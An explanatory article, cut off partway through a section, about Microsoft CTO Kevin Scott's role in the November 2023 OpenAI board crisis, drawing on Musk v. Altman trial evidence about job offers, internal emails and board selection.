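# Kevin Scott and Microsoft in the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

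## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how did Microsoft respond?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer since January 2017, is the executive most responsible for its partnership with OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the lab's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, got a few minutes' warning. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who fired him were leaving the board. During those days, Scott offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, explained the firing to his colleagues and gave his opinion of possible members of a new board. The job offer was public from the start. The rest became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. The case went to trial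 in April and May 2026.

Scott was not enthusiastic about OpenAI at first. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. They include emails from January 2018 in which Scott complained that the lab was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. He recognized that OpenAI was quickly winning respect among AI researchers, and he worried that it would leave for Amazon and disparage Microsoft. But he still wasn't sure its goodwill was worth the price.

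What changed his mind was Google. In June 2019 he wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, that he had studied how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and had become "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as the explanation of why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own. According to Nadella's later testimony, he and Scott drove the decision between them, having concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment that July. (Musk's side chose these exhibits to support his claims, so they are only part of the record.)

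### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company under the charity, so that it could raise money from investors while limiting what they could earn. Hood noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". When Scott had first heard of a commercial arm, in March 2018, he wondered in an email to Nadella whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it, since he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that a closed business could be built on it.

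The charity's directors stayed in charge of OpenAI. In its announcement of Altman's firing, OpenAI (2023) described this nonprofit board as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most of the directors were independent, and those who were held no equity. The board's job was to advance the charity's mission, not to look after investors. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) benefits all humanity.

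In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors, in this case four, to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

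Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive. It had followed its first $1 billion investment with a deal for up to $2 billion in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total commitment to about $13 billion. In return, it had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and approval rights over certain major decisions, such as a merger. It also owned nearly half of the capped-profit company.

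### The five days

On the night of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they were firing Altman. She had less than 24 hours to prepare to become interim chief executive. The directors told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday, and the announcement went up on OpenAI's website immediately.

The directors said they removed Altman because they had concluded, after what they called a deliberative review, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. They said they no longer had confidence in him, but gave no example of what he had been less than candid about.

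The same announcement removed Brockman as chairman but kept him on as president. A few hours later he wrote to staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three more people also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to a report by The Information cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Scott understood that many more researchers were telling Altman and Brockman they would follow.

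Over the weekend OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported on Sunday, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Altman had told investors he would want a new board and a new governance structure if he returned. That day, 19 November, the directors instead replaced Murati, two days into the job, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would be joining Microsoft.

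On Monday, Shear wrote on X that the process and communications around Altman's removal had gone "very badly". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that he promised to hire an independent investigator, who would write a report within 30 days. He also planned to reform the management team in light of the departures, at a time when OpenAI risked losing most of its staff.

That same day nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the nonprofit board calling for the directors to resign and Altman to return. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) put the count at roughly 745 of about 770 employees, or some 97%. The quoted versions of the letter differ a little. In Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, the staff told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing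 OpenAI"; in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit in protest*, they said the directors "did not have the competence" to do so. Both versions contain the threat that the staff "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone.

The letter said that employees "may choose to" resign, a softer threat than the headlines suggested, and signing it did not require anyone to leave. The list of signatories partly made up for the mild wording. Murati signed, though the board had picked her to replace Altman three days earlier. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and was still a director, also signed the call for the board to resign.

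On Tuesday 21 November Scott said publicly that OpenAI's staff could have jobs at Microsoft at their existing pay. The same day Altman negotiated over who would sit on a new board, consulting Microsoft's executives by text message. Late that night OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair the new board, joined by the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Taylor would also handle the investigation into Altman's firing.

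### Microsoft's three plans

Microsoft had no say in the firing, and Nadella and Scott learned of it only shortly before it happened. Accounts differ on how the news reached Scott. In Charles Duhigg's reconstruction, published in The New Yorker in December 2023, Nadella phoned Scott and found that he had already heard. Scott gave his own account in an email to colleagues, which *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) dates to 7:31 on the Sunday morning. He wrote that Murati called both him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman, and that neither man had any inkling before that. Both accounts could be true if Murati called the two men separately and Nadella then called Scott. If they conflict, Scott's is the better evidence on this point, since he was describing a call he had taken himself less than two days earlier.

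Nadella then called D'Angelo and pressed him for details. D'Angelo repeated the public explanation, that Altman had not been consistently candid, and Nadella hung up in frustration. According to Duhigg's article, as summarised in Bizz Buzz's *How OpenAI fired Sam Altman* (2023), several people at Microsoft thought the decision "mind-bogglingly stupid". On a video call with Nadella, the executives outlined three possible responses.

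Plan A was to steady the situation by supporting Murati, and to work with her to find out whether the directors would reverse their decision or at least explain it. Nadella's public statement of 17 November, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), fits this plan closely. He told customers that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI, "with full access to everything we need" for its plans, and that it remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". He did not mention Altman. The statement was partly meant to calm investors after Microsoft's main AI supplier had lost its chief executive without notice.

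The plan depended on Murati being in office and on the directors being willing to talk. By Sunday night she was no longer in office, and the closest thing to an explanation was Shear's promise of a report within a month.

Plan B was to use Microsoft's considerable leverage to get Altman reappointed and to change the membership of the nonprofit board. There is plenty of evidence that Nadella pursued it early. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, he texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella replied. "I have one idea." Fortune (2026) later described him as working with Altman to pressure the directors. By Monday he was campaigning publicly in interviews. The headline of Rachyl Jones's report, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (2023), also included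 his comment on how Microsoft had found out, "Surprises are bad". After a day of these interviews, Axios concluded that Microsoft could live with Altman at either company and would reject only OpenAI's existing board and governance structure.

Under Plan C, Microsoft would hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and in effect rebuild OpenAI in-house. Nadella announced this in a statement on the night of 19 November. He said he looked forward to getting to know Shear and OpenAI's new leadership team, even though Microsoft was hiring some of their best people. He was also "extremely excited" that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would be joining Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team, and he promised to move quickly to give them the resources they needed.

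The text messages show that Microsoft pursued its plans at the same time, rather than turning to the next when the last one failed. By 8:25 on Saturday evening, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, had the papers ready to create a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could take in Altman and his team. Murati was still interim chief executive and would be for another day, and Microsoft was publicly supporting her while privately talking to Altman.

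Microsoft seems to have preferred Altman's return to OpenAI over hiring him, though on the Tuesday it was easy to think otherwise. Axios called his move to Microsoft "Plan A" and his return to an independent OpenAI "Plan B", nearly the reverse of Duhigg's order. Nadella later testified that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", only better than watching them all leave for a competitor. He had a reason to play down Microsoft's interest in the hire, because the company was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. But Duhigg had reported the hire as the last of the three plans more than two years before the trial, and Nadella's actions support that account. He spent the Tuesday helping to arrange Altman's return to OpenAI, even though Altman's move to Microsoft had already been announced.

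Altman never joined Microsoft. On the night of 21 November, he wrote that joining the company had clearly been the best path for him and the team when he decided on it on Sunday evening, but that "with the new board and w satya's support" he looked forward to returning to OpenAI. Nadella said he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board" and called them a first essential step towards more stable and better-informed governance.

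Microsoft's hiring plan helped push OpenAI's directors to settle, even though no one was hired. Until Sunday night, employees who wanted to resign in protest would have had to look for new jobs on their own. After Nadella's announcement, they could leave together for a group led by Altman, and by Monday they had told the directors so in writing. Fortune judged in 2026 that the prospect of mass defections forced the directors to give way. The timing supports that judgment, since the directors had resisted Altman and the investors all weekend and settled the day after the employee letter.

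## What did Scott offer OpenAI's staff in public?

Scott made his offer in a two-sentence post on X on Tuesday 21 November, the day after the employee letter. Addressing "my partners at OpenAI", he wrote that Microsoft had seen their petition and appreciated their "desire potentially to join Sam Altman at Microsoft's new AI Research Lab". He told them that, "if needed", they had a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation and advances our collective mission". CNBC (2023), The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* and CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says* all quote this post and no other by Scott.

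Scott did not say exactly who qualified for the offer. He thanked people for a petition and for wanting to join Altman, which suggests he was writing to those who had signed it. The Hill reported an offer to employees who had threatened to resign, while CRN reported one to any interested OpenAI employee. The difference hardly mattered in practice, because all but about 25 employees had signed the petition.

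The words "if needed" mattered more, because Scott did not explain what would trigger the offer. CNBC could not establish whether it depended on Altman working at Microsoft, and Scott did not answer its request for comment. PCMag's *Microsoft: We're Ready to Pay All OpenAI Employees to Join us* treated the offer as a plan in case Altman did not get his old job back. That reading fits best with what Nadella had told CNBC on the Monday. He said that he wanted to continue the partnership, which depended on OpenAI's people "staying there or coming to Microsoft", and that he was "open to both options". He did not confirm in that interview that Altman and Brockman would come. Scott was texting Altman about possible directors on the day of the post, so he knew that the new lab might never open. The condition let him promise jobs to a partner's entire staff without asking any of them to quit.

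According to the employee letter, Microsoft had already promised jobs to OpenAI's staff. On the Monday, the public had only the employees' word for this, and theSkimm cautioned that they might be wrong. Scott, a senior Microsoft executive, removed that doubt by making the promise under his own name in his post. He also promised a level of pay, which the letter's sentence about jobs did not mention.

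But Scott did not say whether "compensation" meant salary alone or salary plus equity. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had been more exact a day earlier. CRN reported that he offered to match "full cash & equity OTE" (on-target earnings, what an employee makes in a year if they hit their goals). *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report, puts OpenAI's base salaries at $300,000 and up, and equity packages at $2 million over four years. If the equity arrives in equal yearly parts, it adds $500,000 a year, so for someone on a $300,000 salary, a match on salary alone would have replaced three-eighths of the package.

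Scott also didn't specify how long the offer would stand, how long Microsoft would keep paying the matched amount, or which company would be the employer. The letter mentions a subsidiary, while Scott wrote of "a role at Microsoft". His post on X was not an employment contract and gave no job titles, start dates or terms. According to Best of AI, OpenAI's staff regarded the match as a verbal agreement, and some thought Microsoft was unlikely to honour it.

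Scott's closing phrase, "our collective mission", echoed the word "mission" in the employee letter. The staff had told the directors that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", in the text that Fox Business published. They meant OpenAI's mission, and Scott wrote as though Microsoft shared it. But at the trial in May 2026, Nadella testified that Microsoft was a for-profit company and that its responsibility was to its shareholders, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Employees who moved to Microsoft might have kept their pay and their research, but they would have left the charity whose directors could overrule investors.

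### The $25 billion estimate

Microsoft had begun preparing for these hires three days before Scott's post. On the evening of Saturday 18 November, Brad Smith wrote to Altman about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stands for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). GeekWire reports that the papers were already prepared and could be filed as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday morning. Microsoft could then put money into the subsidiary, Smith wrote, and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". According to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, Microsoft had established the company by Saturday morning, but Smith's message shows that it had not yet filed the papers that evening. Microsoft had still done the legal work before the directors appointed Shear or any employee signed the letter.

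Microsoft hurried because Nadella feared that employees would leave en masse, according to Courthouse News's report on his testimony. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI. Offering everyone a job would protect Microsoft from its competitors as well as put pressure on OpenAI's directors.

Absorbing the team would also have been expensive. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost at roughly $25 billion, which Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. According to GeekWire, this would have matched the staff's compensation and their unvested equity, meaning shares OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned and would normally lose by leaving. The American Bazaar, reporting on Nadella's trial testimony, also describes the estimate as Microsoft's.

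Other evidence points to OpenAI as the source of the number. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes a text exchange between Altman, Nadella and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Lightcap said that buying out the staff's equity would cost $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares and $25 billion without them. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) names the same three participants. Lightcap is the more likely source, since an OpenAI executive was better placed than anyone at Microsoft to know what each employee held. Nadella could still have honestly confirmed the figure as the one Microsoft was using.

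Lightcap's texts also indicate that $25 billion was probably the cost of buying out the staff's whole stake in OpenAI, not just of replacing what they stood to forfeit. The $4 billion difference between his two totals was equity that Sutskever had already earned. If one total included Sutskever's vested shares, both presumably included everyone else's.

$25 billion spread over about 770 employees is roughly $32 million each. At $300,000 each, their salaries would total about $231 million a year, less than 1% of the $25 billion. A $2 million equity package for every employee would add only about $1.5 billion. Most of the rest probably came from older grants that had grown with OpenAI's value, and from a few huge holdings like Sutskever's. The average therefore gives little idea of what an ordinary engineer owned.

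A pending share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) notes that it would have let employees turn some of their stock options into cash. The $25 billion is about 29% of that valuation, a believable share for a start-up's employees to own, which is another reason to think Lightcap was pricing all of their equity. The sum is also nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft would have been paying a price that assumed OpenAI was thriving, while hiring away its staff.

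None of this was public at the time, so employees who read Scott's post had to decide for themselves whether "compensation" covered their shares. The $25 billion figure came out only with the court documents in 2026.

### Would OpenAI's staff really have left?

On Business Insider's figures, an OpenAI employee who resigned in protest one year into a four-year equity package would have given up $1.5 million in unvested equity, as well as a salary. A full match from Microsoft would have cancelled that loss. Because Microsoft made the offer to everyone, it also made staying riskier. An employee who expected most colleagues to leave had to expect OpenAI's shares to lose most of their value, including the ones already earned. Both effects made the threat to resign more credible, and so harder for the directors to ignore.

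Scott's post can account for only part of this, because the staff signed their letter on Monday and he did not post until Tuesday. Sutskever had also changed his mind by Monday. Asked why at the trial, he said he was worried that the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reports. His testimony is direct evidence that one of the four directors took the danger seriously, but he did so before Scott had promised anyone matching pay. On Monday, the staff had Nadella's announcement about Altman and Microsoft's assurance of jobs. Scott's post came on the last day of negotiations and could only strengthen a threat the staff had already made.

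Business Insider reported in December 2023 that the threat was largely a bluff. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* repeats that description from a former employee and adds that others felt pressure to sign the letter. According to DailyAI, current and former staff told Business Insider that they disliked Microsoft's corporate culture, which they saw as slower and more bureaucratic than their own. They also worried about losing money because the share sale was so close.

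The Business Insider interviews are good evidence that OpenAI's employees preferred working for Altman at OpenAI to working for Microsoft, as their letter demanding his return already suggested. But their threat to leave depended on whether they would have preferred Microsoft to an OpenAI that still had its old board, had lost Altman and was losing staff by the day. The interviews are weaker evidence about that choice because people gave them after Altman had won, when nobody at OpenAI had anything to gain from saying that they would happily have gone to Microsoft.

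The doubts about pay are harder to dismiss. Employees who thought Microsoft would match their salary but not their shares faced a real loss, and some of them would probably have stayed at OpenAI or looked elsewhere. The directors couldn't know how many, but they didn't need to believe that all 745 signatories would leave, because losing a few hundred researchers and engineers would have been bad enough.

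The most sought-after staff evidently had places to go other than Microsoft. Benioff offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, if they joined Salesforce's AI research team immediately. His terms on equity were clearer than Scott's. Jim Fan, a senior AI scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that his team would be interested in OpenAI's engineers, researchers and product specialists, according to CRN.

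However, Benioff wanted only researchers, and they had to resign first. Microsoft's offer covered the whole company, including people with less marketable skills, and nobody had to resign to keep the option. It would also have kept colleagues together under Altman, whereas Salesforce and Nvidia might have hired individuals away over the following weeks.

### Reactions inside Microsoft

The offer angered many of Microsoft's own employees, as Business Insider reported in *Some Microsoft employees fume over the company's open offer*. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) summarises their complaints. Microsoft had announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023, and in February it cut even staff working on cloud computing and AI, its priorities for growth. In May Nadella froze salaries and reduced the budget for bonuses and stock awards, and in July Microsoft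 laid off more people beyond the original 10,000.

Then Scott offered to match the pay of hundreds of OpenAI employees. One Microsoft employee asked about loyal colleagues who had spent the year "working 12+ hours daily and living in constant fear" of losing their jobs, and recalled hearing that there was no budget to hire more people. Another complained that Microsoft was creating "different classes of employees". Others thought the new unit might be good for their Microsoft stock. The Microsoft employees had only Scott's open-ended promise to go on and did not know about the $25 billion.

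By the time these complaints reached the press, Altman was back at OpenAI and the offer no longer mattered. On Wednesday 22 November Scott sent Microsoft's staff a memo, which appears with one from Nadella in The Verge's *Read Microsoft's internal memos about the chaos at OpenAI* (2023). He called being part of the team at Microsoft "both humbling and inspiring" and working with OpenAI's team a privilege. Neowin's *Microsoft says it "will continue to support our colleagues at OpenAI"* (2023) quotes the memo in its headline. A day after offering those colleagues jobs at Microsoft, Scott was writing about them as people who would stay at OpenAI. Nadella did much the same on X, praising OpenAI's staff for "remaining calm and resolute" over the five days.

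The Verge also questioned whether Microsoft had ever had room for two senior AI leaders. Scott already ran the company's AI work. An Altman lab with several hundred researchers and engineers would have overlapped with his job, so he had some reason to hope that nobody would accept his offer.

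## What did Scott say in private about the firing and the new board?

On the morning of Sunday 19 November, two days before he offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, Scott emailed colleagues about why he thought Altman had been fired. He wrote to Frank X. Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, and also addressed the email to Nadella, Smith, Hood and Caitlin McCabe. The directors had said almost nothing about their reasons, and Scott offered to help Shaw "with the timeline and with our best understanding of what was going on". Shaw was probably drafting an account of events.

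Internal Tech Emails published Scott's email under the heading "Why the OpenAI board really fired Sam Altman", but Scott was less sure than the heading implies. He wrote "our best understanding" and "I think", and he was describing a dispute inside another company less than two days after hearing of it.

### Scott's explanation

Scott began with Sutskever, who he thought had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". He described two. The first was a shortage of chips, which OpenAI's researchers needed to train new models and its product teams needed to serve customers. Each team could blame the other for its shortage. Scott saw this as a normal tension. The second issue was personal. Sutskever resented that Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki.

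A researcher who loses arguments like these with the chief executive can usually only accept the decision or leave. But Sutskever was also a director, so he could take his complaint to the nonprofit board and vote on it himself. He needed three more votes. Scott thought the other directors were open to persuasion because they lacked experience and because two were "effective altruism folks". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible with the money and time available, and many of its members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Scott evidently meant Toner and McCauley, who, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, had both worked in the movement.

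He concluded that the directors had misjudged what would follow. Whatever worried them about OpenAI, firing Altman would make it worse.

There is good evidence that computing was scarce. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity", and two weeks later that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people. But if products were crowding out research, Scott and Microsoft were partly responsible. According to Murati's deposition, which GeekWire reviewed, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested again.

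Sutskever later supported Scott's point about inexperience. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that the process leading to Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was answering a lawyer for OpenAI, which had an interest in making the old board look bad. But Sutskever was one of the four directors who fired Altman, so he was also criticising his own conduct. The board had also lost an experienced businessman in March 2023, when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, a friend of Scott's, stepped down.

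The point doesn't fit D'Angelo well, since he was running his own technology company. He was also the only one of the four to keep his seat, under a settlement that Altman put to Scott and his colleagues two days after the email.

### The directors' reasons

Sutskever testified at the trial that the directors chose the words "not consistently candid" carefully, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the case for The Verge. Lopatto recalled that the phrase was still so vague that it prompted speculation that Altman had done something criminal.

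The firing drew on a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to shut the discussions down.

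In Scott's account, Sutskever took a grievance to directors who were easily swayed, but according to Sutskever's deposition, the directors played a more active part. He had already discussed Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots, and he wrote the memo at their request. He also was not an obvious ally of Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to effective altruism, and said he had dealt with them only infrequently in 2023. That October, Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival lab. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

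The memo's section on safety alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, thought of sending GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Murati also testified about Altman's candour and a safety review. When Altman took the stand, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley and told him that all four had accused him of dishonesty, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

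The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever did not speak to Kwon about the safety review. He also repeated a story that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, but he did not check it with Lightcap. By 2025 he had concluded that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He had not changed his mind about Altman, though, and at the trial he again described a pattern of lying and of pitting executives against each other, which he said damaged trust and productivity and made it harder to build safe AI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so this testimony went against his own interests.

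Toner and McCauley had complaints that did not depend on the memo. Both testified that nobody told them in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she thought it showed that OpenAI's procedures for important decisions were inadequate. She had already said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the directors and in some cases lied to them.

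Altman disputed this. He called ChatGPT a "research preview" built on existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch. He told the jury he had not been trying to deceive the board, but acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" between them, which is closer to the directors' account than to Scott's.

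### How well Scott's account holds up

Scott was wrong to trace the firing to Sutskever's quarrel with Altman. The ChatGPT launch had troubled McCauley and Toner a year before the firing, and it had nothing to do with Sutskever's position at OpenAI. Sutskever said his own concern also went back about a year. Pachocki was promoted only in the autumn of 2023, so his promotion could have deepened that concern but not started it.

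Sutskever may still have resented the promotion. His testimony about lying does not rule that out, because people often have both a personal motive and a good reason for the same act. He and Scott were also partly describing the same friction. Scott thought that teams short of chips would naturally quarrel, whereas Sutskever blamed Altman for turning executives against each other. Both could be true, and neither the email nor the memo shows how much of the ill feeling Altman caused.

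Scott could hardly have known about the memo that weekend. Only the three independent directors had received it, and D'Angelo had refused to tell Nadella anything beyond the public statement. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, knew far more than the public did, and she had called Scott on the Friday. But he wrote in his email that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck", which suggests that he thought the news had stunned her and did not know about her part in the case against Altman. She may still have been shocked by the firing. Scott also wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to pledge loyalty. He most likely heard this from one of the two men or from people close to them. If so, much of his information came from Altman's side.

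Scott's guess that there had been a power struggle was reasonable given what he knew, and the directors could have corrected it by explaining themselves. Nadella reached a similar view. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that he thought there "must have been some jealousies or communications or what have you". His view doesn't independently support Scott's, because Scott had sent him his email.

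Scott's prediction that the firing would backfire was largely correct, since the directors lost most of their power to supervise Altman as a result. But Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff had helped cause that loss.

Toner did not accept that OpenAI's survival was the right test. She recalled a lawyer warning her that the firing might bring OpenAI down, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director unless she resigned. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which she said that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission". She based this on the charity's purpose, which did not include keeping a particular company alive. Sutskever remembered her making the point to OpenAI's executives during the crisis. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no, so he agreed with Scott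 on that question.

### The text messages about a new board

By Tuesday, the day of the matching offer, Scott was helping to choose the new directors. Altman texted him and Nadella that morning that he had "a positive update, ish". He later told them that things looked reasonably good for a board of five, with Summers confirmed and the other places undecided. Altman asked whether one possible director would be "ok with you", and Nadella replied "No".

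The first public version of the thread redacted the names of people who were not chosen. Most of the names became public on 11 May 2026, when Nadella testified, and GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* listed them. Scott wrote "strong no" and then "Strong strong no" about Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud.

Scott was much warmer about other candidates. He called Belinda Johnson, the former chief operating officer of Airbnb, "great", and Nadella liked the message. Smith, who joined the thread later, proposed Leslie Kilgore, a former chief marketing officer of Netflix, calling her smart, firm and a good listener. Scott agreed that she was "very reasonable" and noted that she had sat on the board of LinkedIn, where he worked before Microsoft bought it.

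Scott's own suggestions included Bing Gordon, a veteran games executive and venture capitalist. Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, whose board he had sat on for 14 years. Scott also suggested Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn, and current or former executives from Coinbase, Eventbrite, Facebook and LiveOps. Most of the people he named were from business, but Amy Rao, a co-chair of Human Rights Watch, was an exception. He then volunteered himself, saying "I can quit for six months and do it". He added that he was "not really serious" and expected Nadella to vote him down. Nadella responded with a thumbs-down.

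These names fit the view in Scott's email that inexperienced directors had caused the crisis, which meant OpenAI needed people who had run large companies. The directors believed the problem was that Altman kept things from the board. On that view, new directors first had to be willing to question him, and choosing candidates in a chat with him was not a good way to find such people. At the trial, Molo asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" so that OpenAI did not blow up.

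By evening Altman had a proposal for a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith objected to Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as "so mercurial" and too risky, and warned that Summers would be deciding Altman's future. Altman did not much like the arrangement either, but he wanted to save OpenAI and had spoken to Summers. He asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

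Scott's preferences had little visible effect on the board that OpenAI announced that night. Greene did not join, but neither did Johnson, Kilgore or anyone he had suggested. Of the 14 people Microsoft put forward, by Lopatto's count, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, ever joined the board. Nadella had suggested her, and OpenAI appointed her later.

### What Nadella and Scott said about the messages in court

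Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. According to GeekWire, he also testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He said people often ask him for advice about their boards.

The thread supports Nadella on who started it, since Altman wrote first that morning and kept asking for opinions. Smith's objection to Summers also failed, so Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. But when Altman asked "Would this person be ok with you?" and "can you live with it?", he was seeking agreement as well as advice. Nadella was also chief executive of a defendant when he gave this evidence, and it helped Microsoft to present the messages as casual suggestions.

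He explained his own objections but not Scott's. Scott had been worried about Google's lead in AI since 2019, so he might well have objected to Greene for the same reason, because she had run Google Cloud. But Scott himself suggested Gordon, who had served on Amazon's board for years. Either Scott had forgotten this or he did not think it disqualified Gordon. He may also have had a different reason for objecting to Greene.

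Scott testified on 13 May, two days after Nadella, but he does not seem to have explained the text thread or his email to Shaw. GeekWire reported that Musk's side questioned him briefly, mainly about his 2018 email on OpenAI's donors and Microsoft's checks before it invested. He said the donor he had in mind was Hoffman, not Musk. GeekWire's report and KTVU's courtroom log record no questions about the thread or the email to Shaw. They are not full transcripts, so a question could have gone unreported, but an answer about Greene would have been newsworthy two days after her name came out.

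## How much power did Microsoft have over the outcome, and what did that show about the governance of AI labs?

Microsoft had no legal power to stop OpenAI's directors from firing Altman or to make them take him back. But he returned within five days, under a new board whose members he had discussed with Microsoft's executives. Microsoft had little formal control over OpenAI through law, bylaws or contracts, but it had a great deal of practical leverage because it could supply or withhold what OpenAI needed.

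### What Microsoft's contracts allowed

Microsoft's formal control came mainly from its right to approve certain decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, described "Major Decisions" that needed the investors' consent, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions required a majority vote, with investors' votes weighted by how much money they had put in. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft's share was 98% at one point.

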